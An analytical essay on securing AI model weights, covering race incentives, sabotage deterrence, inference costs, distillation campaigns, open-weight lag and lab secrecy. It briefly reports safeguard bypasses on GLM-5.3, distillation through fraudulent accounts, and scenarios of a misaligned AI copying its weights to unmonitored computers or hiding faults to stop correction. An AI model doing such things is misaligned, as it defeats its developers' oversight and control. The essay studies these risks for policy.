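
In 2022 a LessWrong reader wondered whether the expectation of theft was already holding down spending on large models. Two later posts on the EA Forum argued that if the risk of theft discourages people from building AGI, removing that risk should encourage them.

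One of the posts suggested that better security could give states more reason to race. A country that wins the race to AGI but loses the weights to its rival will not be ahead for long, so weak security makes winning worth less and losing less of a disaster. Better security makes winning more valuable and losing worse. The writer offered this as one plausible downside and did not claim that security does more harm than good.

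The second post compared two extremes. If anyone could steal any model, nobody would profit from training one, and only a rich philanthropist would build AGI. If theft were impossible, the first company or country to build it could dominate all the others, so everyone would have an enormous incentive to invest. The real world is in between, and the writer suspected that each improvement in security moves it towards the second.

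Suppose, for example, that two countries are competing to build AGI, and being the only one to have it is worth 100. If the loser steals the winner's weights, each country gets 50. If the theft fails, the loser gets nothing. If the theft succeeds with probability p, the winner can expect 100(1 − p) + 50p, or 100 − 50p, and the loser can expect 50p. Winning is therefore worth 100(1 − p) more than losing.

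| Chance that theft succeeds | Value of winning | Value of losing | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 55 | 45 | 10 |
| 50% | 75 | 25 | 50 |
| 10% | 95 | 5 | 90 |

When theft nearly always succeeds, a country has little reason to spend money or take risks to come first. Cutting the chance of theft from 90% to 10% makes coming first nine times as important.

A country that improves only its own security raises the stakes of the race for its rival as much as for itself. Suppose America and China both start with a 90% chance of being robbed, and America cuts its own to 10% while China does nothing. The difference between winning and losing rises from 10 to 50 for both countries, because America can now expect to keep what it builds, and China, if it loses, can no longer count on stealing from America.

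Grace's game can also be extended so that a player who has fallen behind can steal the other's AI and keep its ten units. If theft never succeeds, building alone is worthwhile as long as the chance of disaster is below 45%. If theft succeeds half the time, the limit falls to about 27%. If it succeeds nine times in ten, building alone is never worthwhile. On these assumptions, better security makes a country willing to accept a greater risk of disaster for the chance to be first.

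### Why investors didn't wait for better security

The second poster noticed that if the argument were right, nobody should have been spending much on AGI while governments could easily steal it. Yet OpenAI had just raised $40 billion with AGI as its explicit goal. The poster had no explanation and asked readers for one.

Part of the answer is probably that investors and governments want different things. An investor in OpenAI wants paying customers. If a Chinese intelligence agency had a copy of the weights, it might be a serious military problem, but OpenAI would lose few customers, since few American banks or hospitals would buy a service based on a stolen model. The 100 and 50 in the example may describe how two hostile governments see AGI, but they describe a company's profits poorly. If the race is mainly among American companies, as Ó hÉigeartaigh thinks, stopping foreign spies should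 change its pace only a little.

Stolen weights may also be worth less than the example assumes. Suppose a thief short of compute gets only 10 from a stolen copy, and the original owner keeps 90. If the chance of theft is p, winning is then better than losing by 100 − 20p. Cutting p from 90% to 10% raises the difference only from 82 to 98, so the reason to race was already strong and security adds little to it.

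Critics of lab security can't consistently claim both that theft hardly matters and that preventing it transforms everyone's incentives. Cottier's evidence on GPT-3 suggested that a rival gains little from stolen weights unless it also has the compute and staff to build the next model. If that is right, better security can't do much to intensify a race. If theft does make the two sides equal, security may encourage racing, but it also protects something extremely valuable.

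Secure weights don't guarantee sole possession either. An article in Lawfare argues that a race is the wrong picture of AI competition, because the competition has no finish line and AI knowledge is "leaky", so others rapidly copy and distil it. A lab that stops every thief could still lose much of its lead to rivals who train on its model's answers or work out its methods themselves. The gap between winning and losing is therefore smaller than the example implies, even when p is zero.

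The argument also applies only to races. Its second author accepted that the case for security is much stronger for people who mainly worry about misuse, since security keeps models away from terrorists and criminals. The author also thought poor security could have one advantage, because a company that knew it couldn't protect a dangerous model might decide not to build it. The labs' record gives little reason to rely on this. By 2026 Anthropic had admitted that its safeguards did not cover some attacks by states, and it kept building more capable models.

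### What a leader does with a secure lead

The main reply is that a secure lead gives a country time. Situational Awareness contrasts a lead of one to two years with a lead of one to two months. With the longer lead, a country could stop for an extra six months at the critical stage to make sure its AI was under control. With the shorter lead, it would not have time to stop at all. Aschenbrenner thought the danger of self-destruction was greatest in a close race, and theft can quickly erase a lead.

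In terms of Grace's game, he is saying that the chance of disaster isn't fixed. Security may make a country willing to accept more risk, but it may also give the country a chance to reduce the risk. Which effect is larger depends on how the leader uses its time, and a secure lead doesn't oblige anyone to slow down. A lab that is two years ahead of China may be only two months ahead of another American lab. Deogin doubted that a government would slow down after persuading itself that national survival depended on staying ahead. Aschenbrenner gave this doubt some support when he complained that the labs put commercial interests first whenever security required a hard choice, since a company that won't accept a small delay for security may not accept a long one for safety.

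In one of Grace's more detailed models, one player puts all its effort into building AI, while the other divides its effort between building AI and making it safe. Half of the second player's safety work also helps the first. With the numbers she chose, the second player does best by working only on safety. It gives up an even chance of winning and is certain to lose, but making its rival safer is worth more than that chance. This result depends on safety research reaching the rival. Guarding weights doesn't prevent that, but the clearances and closed rooms that Aschenbrenner wanted for algorithmic secrets could, unless the labs deliberately published their safety work.

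Another reply is that rivals race regardless, as the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo believes. If everyone is already going as fast as possible, a bigger prize can't make them go faster. This describes the American companies well, since they raised huge sums despite their poor security. It is less convincing for China, which on the evidence up to October 2026 was not racing to superintelligence and so could still be provoked into it.

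A secure lead might also invite an attack. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the usual reasons for racing are self-defeating. A country races because it believes that superintelligence would give it a decisive military advantage and that states act rationally to survive. But if both beliefs are true, its rival has strong reason to stop it by force before it succeeds. A rival that expects to steal a copy has less to fear, so if better security prevents theft, the rival might decide to wreck the project instead.

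### Spies who calm their governments

In 2022 an EA Forum reader suggested in passing that espionage can make a race safer by reassuring governments. In 2025 a much more elaborate plan made spying central.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) opposed a Manhattan Project for AI and argued that no country could safely try to win outright. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. Schmidt and Wang had themselves done a good deal to promote the race narrative. Schmidt had chaired a national commission that warned about China's progress in AI, and in January 2025 Wang had taken out a full-page newspaper advertisement to tell President Trump that "America Must Win the AI War".

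Hendrycks and colleagues reasoned that a superpower will not tolerate a rival building superintelligence, because the rival can use it to dominate everyone or may lose control of it, in which case everyone may die. The threatened country will therefore sabotage the project, which is much easier than protecting it. Once its spies find out what the rival is doing, insiders or hackers can quietly spoil a training run. If that fails, the country can openly attack a data centre's cooling or power supply or, as a last resort, bomb it. Since both sides know this, neither dares to seriously bid for dominance. They call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

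On this view, perfect security would be dangerous. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit their defences against missiles, because a country that felt safe from retaliation might be tempted to strike first. Hendrycks and colleagues similarly want countries to agree not to build heavily fortified data centres. They want models protected against well-funded terrorists and disloyal employees, but not against the most capable states. This protection is roughly level 3 on RAND's scale, which OpenAI and Anthropic had reached or nearly reached by December 2026.

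Hendrycks and colleagues had practical reasons too. Shutting out a superpower could take years, and more than a tenth of the researchers at most American AI companies are Chinese nationals. Forcing them out would send their skills abroad, and many of their colleagues would also struggle to get security clearance. Hendrycks and colleagues thought a model that could help make biological weapons might do far more harm if it became public than if China stole it, because terrorists are more likely than a superpower to use such weapons. They take superintelligence as seriously as Aschenbrenner does, but rank these dangers in almost the reverse order.

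Their plan depends on sabotage being reliable, which Rendall and colleagues give reasons to doubt. Cyberattacks might not be able to stop a large AI programme, and bombing a nuclear power's data centres could start a nuclear war. Leaders who regard superintelligence as science fiction are unlikely to take that risk, at least until they see a rival's AI improving at an alarming rate. By then an attack might be too late, or leaders might launch it in a panic.

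The calming effect of espionage is also uncertain. Missiles are easy to count, but as Rendall and colleagues point out, even AI developers measure their own systems' abilities badly, so a spy could easily overstate a rival's progress. An accurate report can also cause alarm if the rival is ahead. The reader in 2022 considered only the reassuring case, in which spies find that a competitor is far behind.

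Protecting weights needn't stop a government from learning what its rivals have built. *Superintelligence Strategy* classes the theft of weights as covert sabotage, a step above ordinary spying. A lab that concentrated on protecting its weights could make them very hard to steal while a foreign agency went on reading its employees' messages. Hendrycks and colleagues thought a single unknown flaw in an iPhone or an office chat program would usually be enough to do that. Aschenbrenner's programme would stop much of this spying too, because it also protects algorithmic secrets, which those messages contain. Foreign governments would then have to guess how far ahead the Americans were.

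## 2024 to 2026: What stolen weights are worth when running a model is costly

Cottier's estimate that a stolen model would be cheap to run was based on models that answered at once. In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, which writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI published a chart showing that o1's score on a hard mathematics test rose as it used more compute on each problem. Improving answers this way is called inference scaling. It moved part of the cost of a good answer from training to running the model, which a thief still has to pay for. This strengthened the 2022 sceptics' argument that weights were worth little without compute.

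### Ord's argument

The philosopher Toby Ord worked out what this meant for stolen weights in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025). At the time, lab employees were telling reporters that training models much larger than GPT-4 had brought only modest gains. Ord considered what would happen if training compute stayed near GPT-4's level and labs improved their models by using more compute on each answer.

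He compared the two kinds of spending with a rule of thumb expressed in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Pre-training is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.

*Effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference*

If ten times more inference compute helps as much as 0.7 orders of magnitude more pre-training, a model that uses 100 times more compute on each task should do about as well as one with 25 times more pre-training (10^1.4 ≈ 25). This rate fits earlier studies, which found that ten times more inference often helped as much as three to ten times more pre-training. The rule stops working once a model can't make use of more time. Many techniques reached that point, although OpenAI's o3 could use 10,000 times as much compute as the company's smallest reasoning model.

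A lab does extra pre-training only once, but extra inference uses more compute on every task. If each copy of a model needs 100 times more compute, chips that could have run a million copies can run only 10,000. Ord made this calculation for a developer that has just finished training a model. It also applies to a thief with a fixed number of chips, who could do only 1% as much work with the stolen model as with an equally capable one whose ability came from pre-training.

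Ord concluded that the value of stealing weights would stop rising. The thief would save only the cost of training a GPT-4-level model, and that cost was falling about fourfold a year. A thief who wanted to use the model on the scale of a leading lab would spend far more on running it than the lab had spent on training it.

In July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI showed how little weights can be worth to a business without enough chips. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after unveiling its Kimi K3 model because it didn't have enough compute to meet demand. This happened even though Moonshot owned the weights and employed the people who had made them. A thief trying to start a similar service would have lacked Moonshot's engineers and suppliers.

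Prices also give Ord some support. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, analysed more than 21,000 published prices and found that the price of using a model of a given quality roughly halved each year over 2025 and 2026. But the cost of a completed task stopped falling, because reasoning models used more and more text per task. So someone who steals the newest model for its best work can't expect that work to be cheap.

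Someone who needs only a fixed level of ability is much better off. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, reports that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than the price of any other transformative technology in history. The supply of chips is growing too. The world's capacity to run AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, grew 4.6-fold in a year, according to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. At that rate, growth would take about three years to offset a hundredfold increase in the compute each task needs. The obstacle Ord describes is therefore real when a model is new, but it shrinks every year afterwards.

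### When the extra compute goes into training

This argument depends on where labs use their compute. A lab can also have a model reason at length about millions of problems and train its next model on the best answers. The next model's weights then contain the improvement, and whoever steals them gets it without paying for the reasoning that produced it.

Ord described a powerful version of this with AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go. A neural network suggested moves by something like intuition, and a search program used the network to look many moves ahead. DeepMind trained the network to predict the moves that the network and search chose together, then repeated the process with the improved network. After 40 days the full system had a rating of 5,185, while the best human players were in the low 3,000s. Without the search, the network still scored 3,055, the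 level of a professional. A thief who took the network but could not afford to run any search would have had an excellent Go player, but one far weaker than DeepMind's full system.

In October 2025 Ord noted that nobody had yet seen a lab make this work repeatedly with language models. But labs were already using a lot of inference in training. OpenAI reportedly used many runs of o1 to train o3, and xAI reportedly used about as much compute on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as on pre-training it. Weights stolen from labs like these incorporate a good deal of reasoning already done during training, though the model still needs more compute when it runs to do its best work.

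Ord softened his claim when he revised the essay for GovAI, a research organisation. In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, Ord (2025) says that scaling inference in deployment would "somewhat" reduce the value of securing weights. His example now supposes that training levels off near GPT-5, instead of GPT-4 as in the version from eight months earlier, so the imagined thief gets a better model.

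Ord also made an exception for someone seeking help with a chemical or biological weapon, who needs very good answers to a few questions and has no reason to run thousands of copies. If that person used 1,000 times the usual compute on one question, then by his rule the answer would be as good as that of a model with about 125 times more pre-training, provided the model could make use of that much compute. This makes misuse easier, but it also makes theft less necessary, because more models become good enough for the purpose, including some that anyone can download.

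### Brundage's case for guarding weights

In 2025, Miles Brundage, who had worked on policy at OpenAI when it withheld GPT-2, defended protecting model weights in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*. He was answering people who think that labs can't keep out the most capable states, or could do so only by slowing their research so much that it wouldn't be worth it.

He agreed with much of what they said, including that no company was more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor, so none could accept security that halved the speed of its research or drove its researchers to a rival. Like Hendrycks and colleagues, he thought the American labs employed too many foreigners to require security clearances.

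Brundage's solution was to concentrate on weights, for much the same reasons as RAND. An engineer can pass on an algorithmic secret in a sentence or two, but writing down a trillion parameters at one a second would take a person more than 30,000 years. Computers copy files much faster, but a lab can limit how quickly data leaves a building. Even the lab's own researchers mostly need only to send requests to the model and receive answers, which are tiny compared with the weights.

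Brundage imagined a data centre that allows this traffic but keeps the weights in. Several people would have to approve any transfer of the weights. Equipment at both ends of each cable would let through only certain kinds of data, guards would watch anyone who came near the chips, and well-funded testers would keep trying to break in. He compared the weights to the private keys that make secure websites possible. The organisations that hold the most important keys use them all the time and routinely protect them from theft, although a stolen key could be worth billions of dollars.

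The comparison with private keys is encouraging, but it makes the problem look easier than it is. A private key is a very small file, and a specialised device can do all the work that involves it, whereas a frontier model runs on whole racks of chips. Brundage admitted that confidential computing, which protects data while a chip is processing it, did not yet work for models of that size. He wanted governments to help pay for the research.

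Brundage's priorities were nearly the reverse of Aschenbrenner's, who thought that algorithmic secrets mattered more than weights until models could do AI research on their own. Brundage suspected that protecting most of the secrets would cost too much. He argued that they are valuable only to someone with the hardware to use them, and only because they lead to better weights or better use of weights. This argument is much more reassuring about criminals than about a large state, which has the hardware and could use a lab's methods to train its own model.

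Critics of weight security could cite R1, an open-weight reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek published in January 2025. Some people concluded from it that a lab could match o1 for a few million dollars. Brundage replied that the full cost was certainly much higher and that American labs were already training more expensive models. He thought some weights would always be worth protecting because of what they had cost, the data used to train them or the tasks they performed. His argument doesn't show that any particular model needs such protection, which depends on who would steal it and what they would do next.

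### What thieves want, and the compute they need

The blogger Dave Banerjee lists the possible motives in *Why Steal Model Weights?* but says little about how much compute each would require, and the amounts differ enormously.

| What the thief wants to do | Compute the thief has to supply | Main limit on the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Sell access to the model | Data centres as efficient as a large lab's | The original owner can charge less |
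| Sell the weights to another state | Almost none | The buyer still has to run the model |
| Publish the weights for ideological reasons | Almost none, since downloaders supply their own | A state that did this would pay a diplomatic price |
| Commit a few serious crimes, such as hacking | Perhaps thousands of dollars' worth | A free model may do as well |
| Watch or influence a whole population | Enough to run the model constantly on a national scale | A free model may do as well |
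| Speed up its own AI research | Enough for many copies and for their experiments | The weights reveal little about how the lab trained the model |

Banerjee doubts that even a state such as Russia could make money by selling access to a stolen model. The lab could release a better model and, because of its size, sell it for less. If the lab had secretly trained the stolen model to respond in a certain way to a passphrase, it could also prove the theft by typing that passphrase into the thief's service.

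The market has since become even worse for such a thief. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that Moonshot priced its new model at half the price of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. On a general index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, Kimi scored 55 and Opus 58. A thief selling access to Opus would have to undercut Kimi, a legal product that was almost as good.

Criminal uses are different, because a few successful runs may be enough. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, October 2026) describes an experiment with GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. The researchers gave the model security fixes for the Firefox browser that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users. The model identified the flaw from each fix and built an attack on it. Once a victim opened a web page, the attacker could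 read files on their computer. The model did this for six versions of Firefox, using about $1,000 of compute for each.

Zhipu had given GLM-5.3 away, so the experiment involved no theft. But a stolen model of that kind would cost no more to run, and almost any criminal could afford $1,000. Ord's argument about running costs is therefore very weak here, as he had recognised by the time he wrote the GovAI version.

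Banerjee thought a thief could gain most from a model that a lab was using internally but had not released. His example is an imaginary GPT-8 that makes AI research five times faster. A country that was behind could steal it, speed up its own research and perhaps overtake the victim. He suggested that the thief could also ask the model about the lab's methods if the lab had trained it on internal documents, though a reader doubted that labs do this.

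His list also includes the possibility that a misaligned AI could copy its own weights to computers that its developer doesn't monitor. Inference scaling makes this harder as well, because the AI would need a great many chips wherever it ran.

### Copying a model through its answers

A rival that can't steal a model may still be able to distil it by training its own model on that model's answers. Toner (2026) testified to the US Senate that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had recently reported Chinese companies doing this to their models.

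The most detailed report was Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). Anthropic accused three companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 150,000 of the exchanges to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 13 million to MiniMax. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and replaced those that Anthropic closed.

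DeepSeek asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step, which is good material for training a reasoning model. It also had Claude grade answers to get grades for training its own model. Anthropic caught MiniMax while its campaign was still running. When Anthropic released a new version of Claude, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

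Google reported a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts against its Gemini model, according to Computer Weekly. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that the White House complained of such campaigns in April.

The number of exchanges doesn't show how much the copying helped. Anthropic asserted that the Chinese labs' rapid progress depended in significant part on what they had taken from American models. It has an interest in saying so, because it supports chip export controls, and Chinese success could otherwise suggest that the controls don't work. In 2025 Brundage had seen no conclusive evidence that DeepSeek distilled R1 from o1, and he noted that R1 still did worse than OpenAI's best models on various tests. But MiniMax probably wouldn't have carried out 13 million exchanges if they hadn't been useful.

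Distillation weakens the case for guarding weights because it bypasses the security around them. The distiller uses the model as a customer, and the lab can only try to recognise suspicious patterns in what customers ask. Wildeford argues in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models* that distillation can also give a rival a better starting point for developing its next models, which is one of the main things Ladish and Heim feared from theft.

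But distillation can't always replace theft. A company that distils a model still has to train its own, and Anthropic pointed out that doing this at scale takes advanced chips. A criminal group that can't train a large model gets nothing from collecting Claude's answers. Distillation also works only on models that a lab lets customers use. MiniMax could switch to the new Claude within a day, but only after Anthropic released it.

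### Waiting for a free equivalent

People who can't train a model can wait for someone to release one with open weights. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured that wait. For each major open-weight model, he found the first publicly available closed model that had scored at least as high on a common index and counted the days between the two.

On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grew by a day each day after that. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Raschka's earlier figures vary without a clear trend. Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind when it came out in 2024, and DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind in 2025.

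The wait depends on what one wants the model to do. On general ability, open-weight models were about four months behind on average in the first part of 2026, according to Epoch AI. In October, Barry calculated from GLM-5.3's results that the gap in cybersecurity was six to seven months (*Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*). Using slightly older models, the UK government's AI Security Institute put the cybersecurity gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025 (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*).

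The measured gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* reports that open models were four to six months behind on nine public tests and eight to ten months behind on eight tests whose questions are secret. Developers may be preparing their models for well-known tests, in which case a short gap on a public index understates how far behind open models are.

Even so, the objection is far stronger than it was in 2022. At that time, the wait for a free model similar in size to GPT-3 had been about two years. By late 2026, stealing a model that was already on sale gave the thief only a two to ten month head start over waiting for a comparable free one. A state would have to risk a diplomatic crisis, and possibly the exposure of its best hackers' methods, to get a model when it could soon download a similar one for free.

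Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, is the clearest example of what can happen in those months. Anthropic called it the first model that could build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish on its own, and gave access only to selected organisations that defend software. They used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in important programs. Then Zhipu published GLM-5.3. In September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) judged in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that the new model had similar abilities to Mythos Preview, and that simple tricks got past the new model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time.

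Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu, but Barry's measurements and the Firefox experiment agree with them about GLM-5.3's skill. If someone had stolen Mythos in April and passed it around, the defenders would have lost their head start. In June, Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that free models had come so close to Mythos that the dispute over restricting it no longer mattered. That was a fair prediction about the autumn, but it leaves out the flaws that people had already found and could begin to repair in the meantime.

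### Whether weights are enough

Nathan Lambert, who builds open models and writes the newsletter Interconnects, thought people were exaggerating what anyone could do with a copy of Mythos. In his Interconnects post *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, written the week of the announcement, he argued that an attacker would need the weights, a harness and enough chips. A harness is the software that lets a model use tools, run programs and keep track of a long task, and Anthropic had probably designed a special one for Mythos.

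Lambert guessed that Mythos had around eight trillion parameters and would need about 100 NVIDIA H100 chips to run, which would cost about $10,000 a day. He warned readers not to rely on these numbers. The daily cost is about 40 times what Cottier had estimated for running BLOOM in 2022. Many more people could download such a model than could afford to run it, so Lambert expected it to make the best attackers more powerful without making every teenager on the internet dangerous.

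He was writing about the danger of publishing a model like Mythos, but his argument applies equally to a stolen copy. It is convincing about teenagers, but a ransomware gang could find $10,000 a day if it expected to earn more, and a state could easily afford it. The harness is also a weaker barrier than it sounds, because outsiders can write their own. Ament and colleagues, who did not work for Zhipu, got GLM-5.3 to attack Firefox.

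In early autumn, when GLM-5.3 had been available for more than a month with little visible damage, Lambert went further and wrote that the world would have been more or less fine if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos in April. He thought there would have been more attacks, but that they would have accelerated what was already happening.

Researchers then disclosed a rush of critical flaws in widely used software, in what people called "Black October". On 30 October, Lambert (2026) revisited his prediction in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* He largely stood by it but said he was nervous, and conceded that "fine" might be the wrong word for an expensive and difficult period of adjustment. He noted that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. The Firefox method, for example, works only if the attacker can get people to visit the right website.

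Even if Lambert is right that GLM-5.3 did not cause a catastrophe, this is weak evidence about what would have followed a theft in April. By the time GLM-5.3 arrived, defenders had spent months using Mythos to look for flaws. Criminals with Mythos on the first day could have attacked software that nobody had yet tried to fix. The later release did less harm partly because Anthropic was able to keep the weights to itself for those months, although nobody can say how much this helped.

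### The thief with chips

The campaigners most feared theft by a state that wants to speed up its AI research. Inference scaling affects such a state in a more complicated way. The state needs chips to run many copies of the stolen model, and more chips to test the ideas those copies produce.

China, the country most often suspected of trying to steal model weights, has far fewer chips than the United States. About 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. If each country used the same share of its chips to run the same model, China could run about a seventh as many copies. It could match the American number by giving each copy a seventh as much compute. By Ord's rule, each copy would then perform as if it had received about a quarter of its actual pre-training compute.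 Between 2020 and 2024, labs increased pre-training compute about fivefold a year, so a fourfold increase took around ten months.

The chip shortage is a serious handicap, but stealing a better model would still help China, because it would be just as short of chips if it used one of its own models or a free one. The shortage may also be less severe than the official figures suggest. Stewart mentions trade data indicating that smugglers brought about $3 billion worth of chips into China through Malaysia.

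How much the state gains from theft then depends on its alternatives. If the model is already on sale, the state can train its own model on the answers or wait a few months for an open-weight equivalent, so the objection is right that stealing the weights would add little. It is also right about anyone who hopes to sell access to a stolen model, since the thief would need a great deal of compute to offer something that others already sell cheaply.

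The objection fails for new models with dangerous skills. A criminal needs only a few thousand dollars of compute to do harm with one, and every month before a free equivalent appears gives defenders time to prepare. The objection fails most clearly for unreleased models that a lab uses in its own research. Nobody can distil those through an API, and Raschka's three-month gap doesn't apply to them, because he could measure only from a closed model's public release. The leading labs now keep their strongest models unreleased, so a state with plenty of chips has more reason to break in than the gap between public models suggests.

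## 2024 to 2026: Whether secured labs can be checked from outside

Outsiders know the least about the unreleased models that a state has most reason to steal, because they can't test these models through an API and there are no customers to notice if one misbehaves. EleutherAI wanted weights published so that researchers could look inside models like GPT-3, which customers could at least use. By 2025, critics of secrecy were worried about models that the public might not know existed.

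### Kokotajlo's argument

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who used to work at OpenAI, described this worry in April 2025 in the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. He thought there was a good chance that a company would train AGI before the end of the decade. He used "AGI" to mean AI at least as good as the best human experts at every intellectual task.

He expected the company to keep its AGI secret for some months. He guessed that labs at the time usually had a new ability for three to nine months before announcing it. He also thought labs were likely to improve their security, partly through siloing, in which each team learns only what it needs for its own work. Once AI did much of the research, fewer employees would need to know about the AGI.

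The company's leaders would then have reasons to stay quiet for longer. They might fear a public backlash, faster work by competitors, or a government order to stop. Kokotajlo pointed out that the Manhattan Project's leaders hid it from Congress partly because they feared Congress would cut off its funding.

A few dozen people would therefore have to judge whether the AI was safe, and a similarly small group of executives and officials would decide which of their warnings to take seriously. Kokotajlo thought the company would tell the president, because a president who knew the secret would see a whistleblower as a traitor. But the White House would hesitate to consult many outside experts, since each might leak. During the Manhattan Project, some physicists worried that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere, and did calculations before deciding it wouldn't. Kokotajlo expected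 equally serious arguments about AGI, but expected them to rest less on calculation and more on guesswork.

He thought the group would most likely end up with a superhuman AI that it wrongly believed to be safe. People can notice and correct many faults in an AI's goals, but some faults would lead the AI to hide them or stop people from fixing them. If the AI was more capable than its overseers and already ran much of the company, one such fault could be catastrophic, and he expected hurried development to produce several.

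If the AI turned out to be safe, a tiny group would have unprecedented power. Howard had made a similar complaint in 2023 about labs that kept full access to their models to themselves. Kokotajlo added that even well-meaning leaders might hold on to power, for instance because they feared being put on trial for risks they had taken earlier.

Meanwhile, the secrecy would not hide the labs' work from the foreign rival it was aimed at. Stalin knew more about the Manhattan Project than Congress did, and Kokotajlo expected the Chinese government to find out what American labs were doing even if it never got the weights.

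He had once believed nearly the opposite, that openness would cause an intense race, and that whoever cut the most corners on safety or used AI most aggressively to seize power would win it. He had thought the best protection was for people with good intentions to get there first. By 2025 he believed that rivals would race about as hard as they could whatever a lab announced, and that only an international agreement would slow them down. He also thought he had underestimated the danger of concentrated power, because even good people might abuse it in the chaos he now expected.

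Kokotajlo's new position was a compromise that would let the public know what the latest systems can do and let scientists study them, while keeping the weights from terrorists. Once AI reached a set level, labs would publish the scores of their best internal models. They would give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored API access to every model they were using internally. They would also publish a safety case, a document explaining why they believe a system doesn't endanger the public, and let employees criticise it online without asking permission. Kokotajlo guessed that this would put 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower into finding faults. He was less sure of these proposals than of the argument behind them, and he admitted that the same small group would still make the decisions.

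None of this requires a lab to leave its weights unprotected. Kokotajlo objects to secrecy, which siloing connects to information security. His argument therefore hardly applies to RAND's recommendations for protecting weights, but it is a much stronger objection to Aschenbrenner's plan to guard algorithmic secrets, which depends on limiting whom researchers can talk to.

Kokotajlo's claim that China will find out anyway also assumes that the labs' security is poor. The security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic suggest that this was still a fair assumption in December 2026. If a lab shut out Chinese intelligence completely, China would learn something new when the lab published its best internal scores, and openness would do more harm than he allows.

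### What competitors would learn

Commenters on the LessWrong copy of *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* were more concerned about American competitors. One doubted that American companies spied on each other as effectively as the Soviet Union had spied on the Manhattan Project. If they don't, a leading lab still has secrets to lose. Rivals would learn which line of research was working from published scores, talkative employees and the thousands of researchers given access, and this would help them raise money to follow it. They could also distil the models. Cottier's estimate that rivals gained most from simply knowing that GPT-3 existed supports this objection.

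Another commenter replied that a rule for every lab would have different effects from disclosure by one. The commenter thought the question was whether a lab further ahead of other American labs would spend more on safety. The commenter also thought that investors and people in the industry already know roughly what is going on, but that the public doesn't and can dismiss what it hears as hype without a credible source.

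The first commenter accepted that more transparency would probably increase spending on safety, but argued that information should ideally flow from reckless companies to careful ones. The companies that spend the most on security may also spend the most on safety, and a disclosure rule would disadvantage them the most.

Nobody has measured how much disclosure would speed up rivals, and the effect surely depends on what a lab discloses. A safety case or a test score reveals little about how the lab trained the model. API access reveals much more, because a rival can train on the model's answers. But ten thousand known researchers with small usage allowances would be far easier to monitor than the anonymous resellers who copied Claude. The first commenter suggested having people read about one transcript in a thousand, with help from AI.

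Others doubted the essay's premises. One thought a lab's lead would be no great mystery, since everyone could name the remaining problems, such as handling longer tasks, improving memory and reducing errors. Another argued that power would end up with whoever chose the goals of a superintelligent AI, whether that was the developers, the president or the winner of a badly flawed public vote. This second objection is a good reason to doubt that disclosure would keep power spread out, but it doesn't affect Kokotajlo's other argument, that a few dozen people are more likely than ten thousand to miss a dangerous fault.

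### Whether the labs have become less open

Researchers at Stanford, Princeton and other universities have scored AI companies on their openness since 2023. The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), gave each of 13 companies a score out of 100 based on whether it had published enough information about topics such as its training data, computing, risk tests and how people use its main model. The researchers used reports from seven of the companies and collected the information on the other six themselves.

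| Year | Average score | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 37 | 54 |
| 2024 | 58 | 85 |
| 2025 | 41 | 95 |

IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14 each. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their training compute, how people used their models and how that use affected the economy.

The averages exaggerate the fall. As Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* notes, the 2025 edition of the Index was the first to change the criteria. It also added new companies, including xAI. In 2024, companies had to write reports for the Index, and many disclosed information for the first time in those reports, which raised that year's scores.

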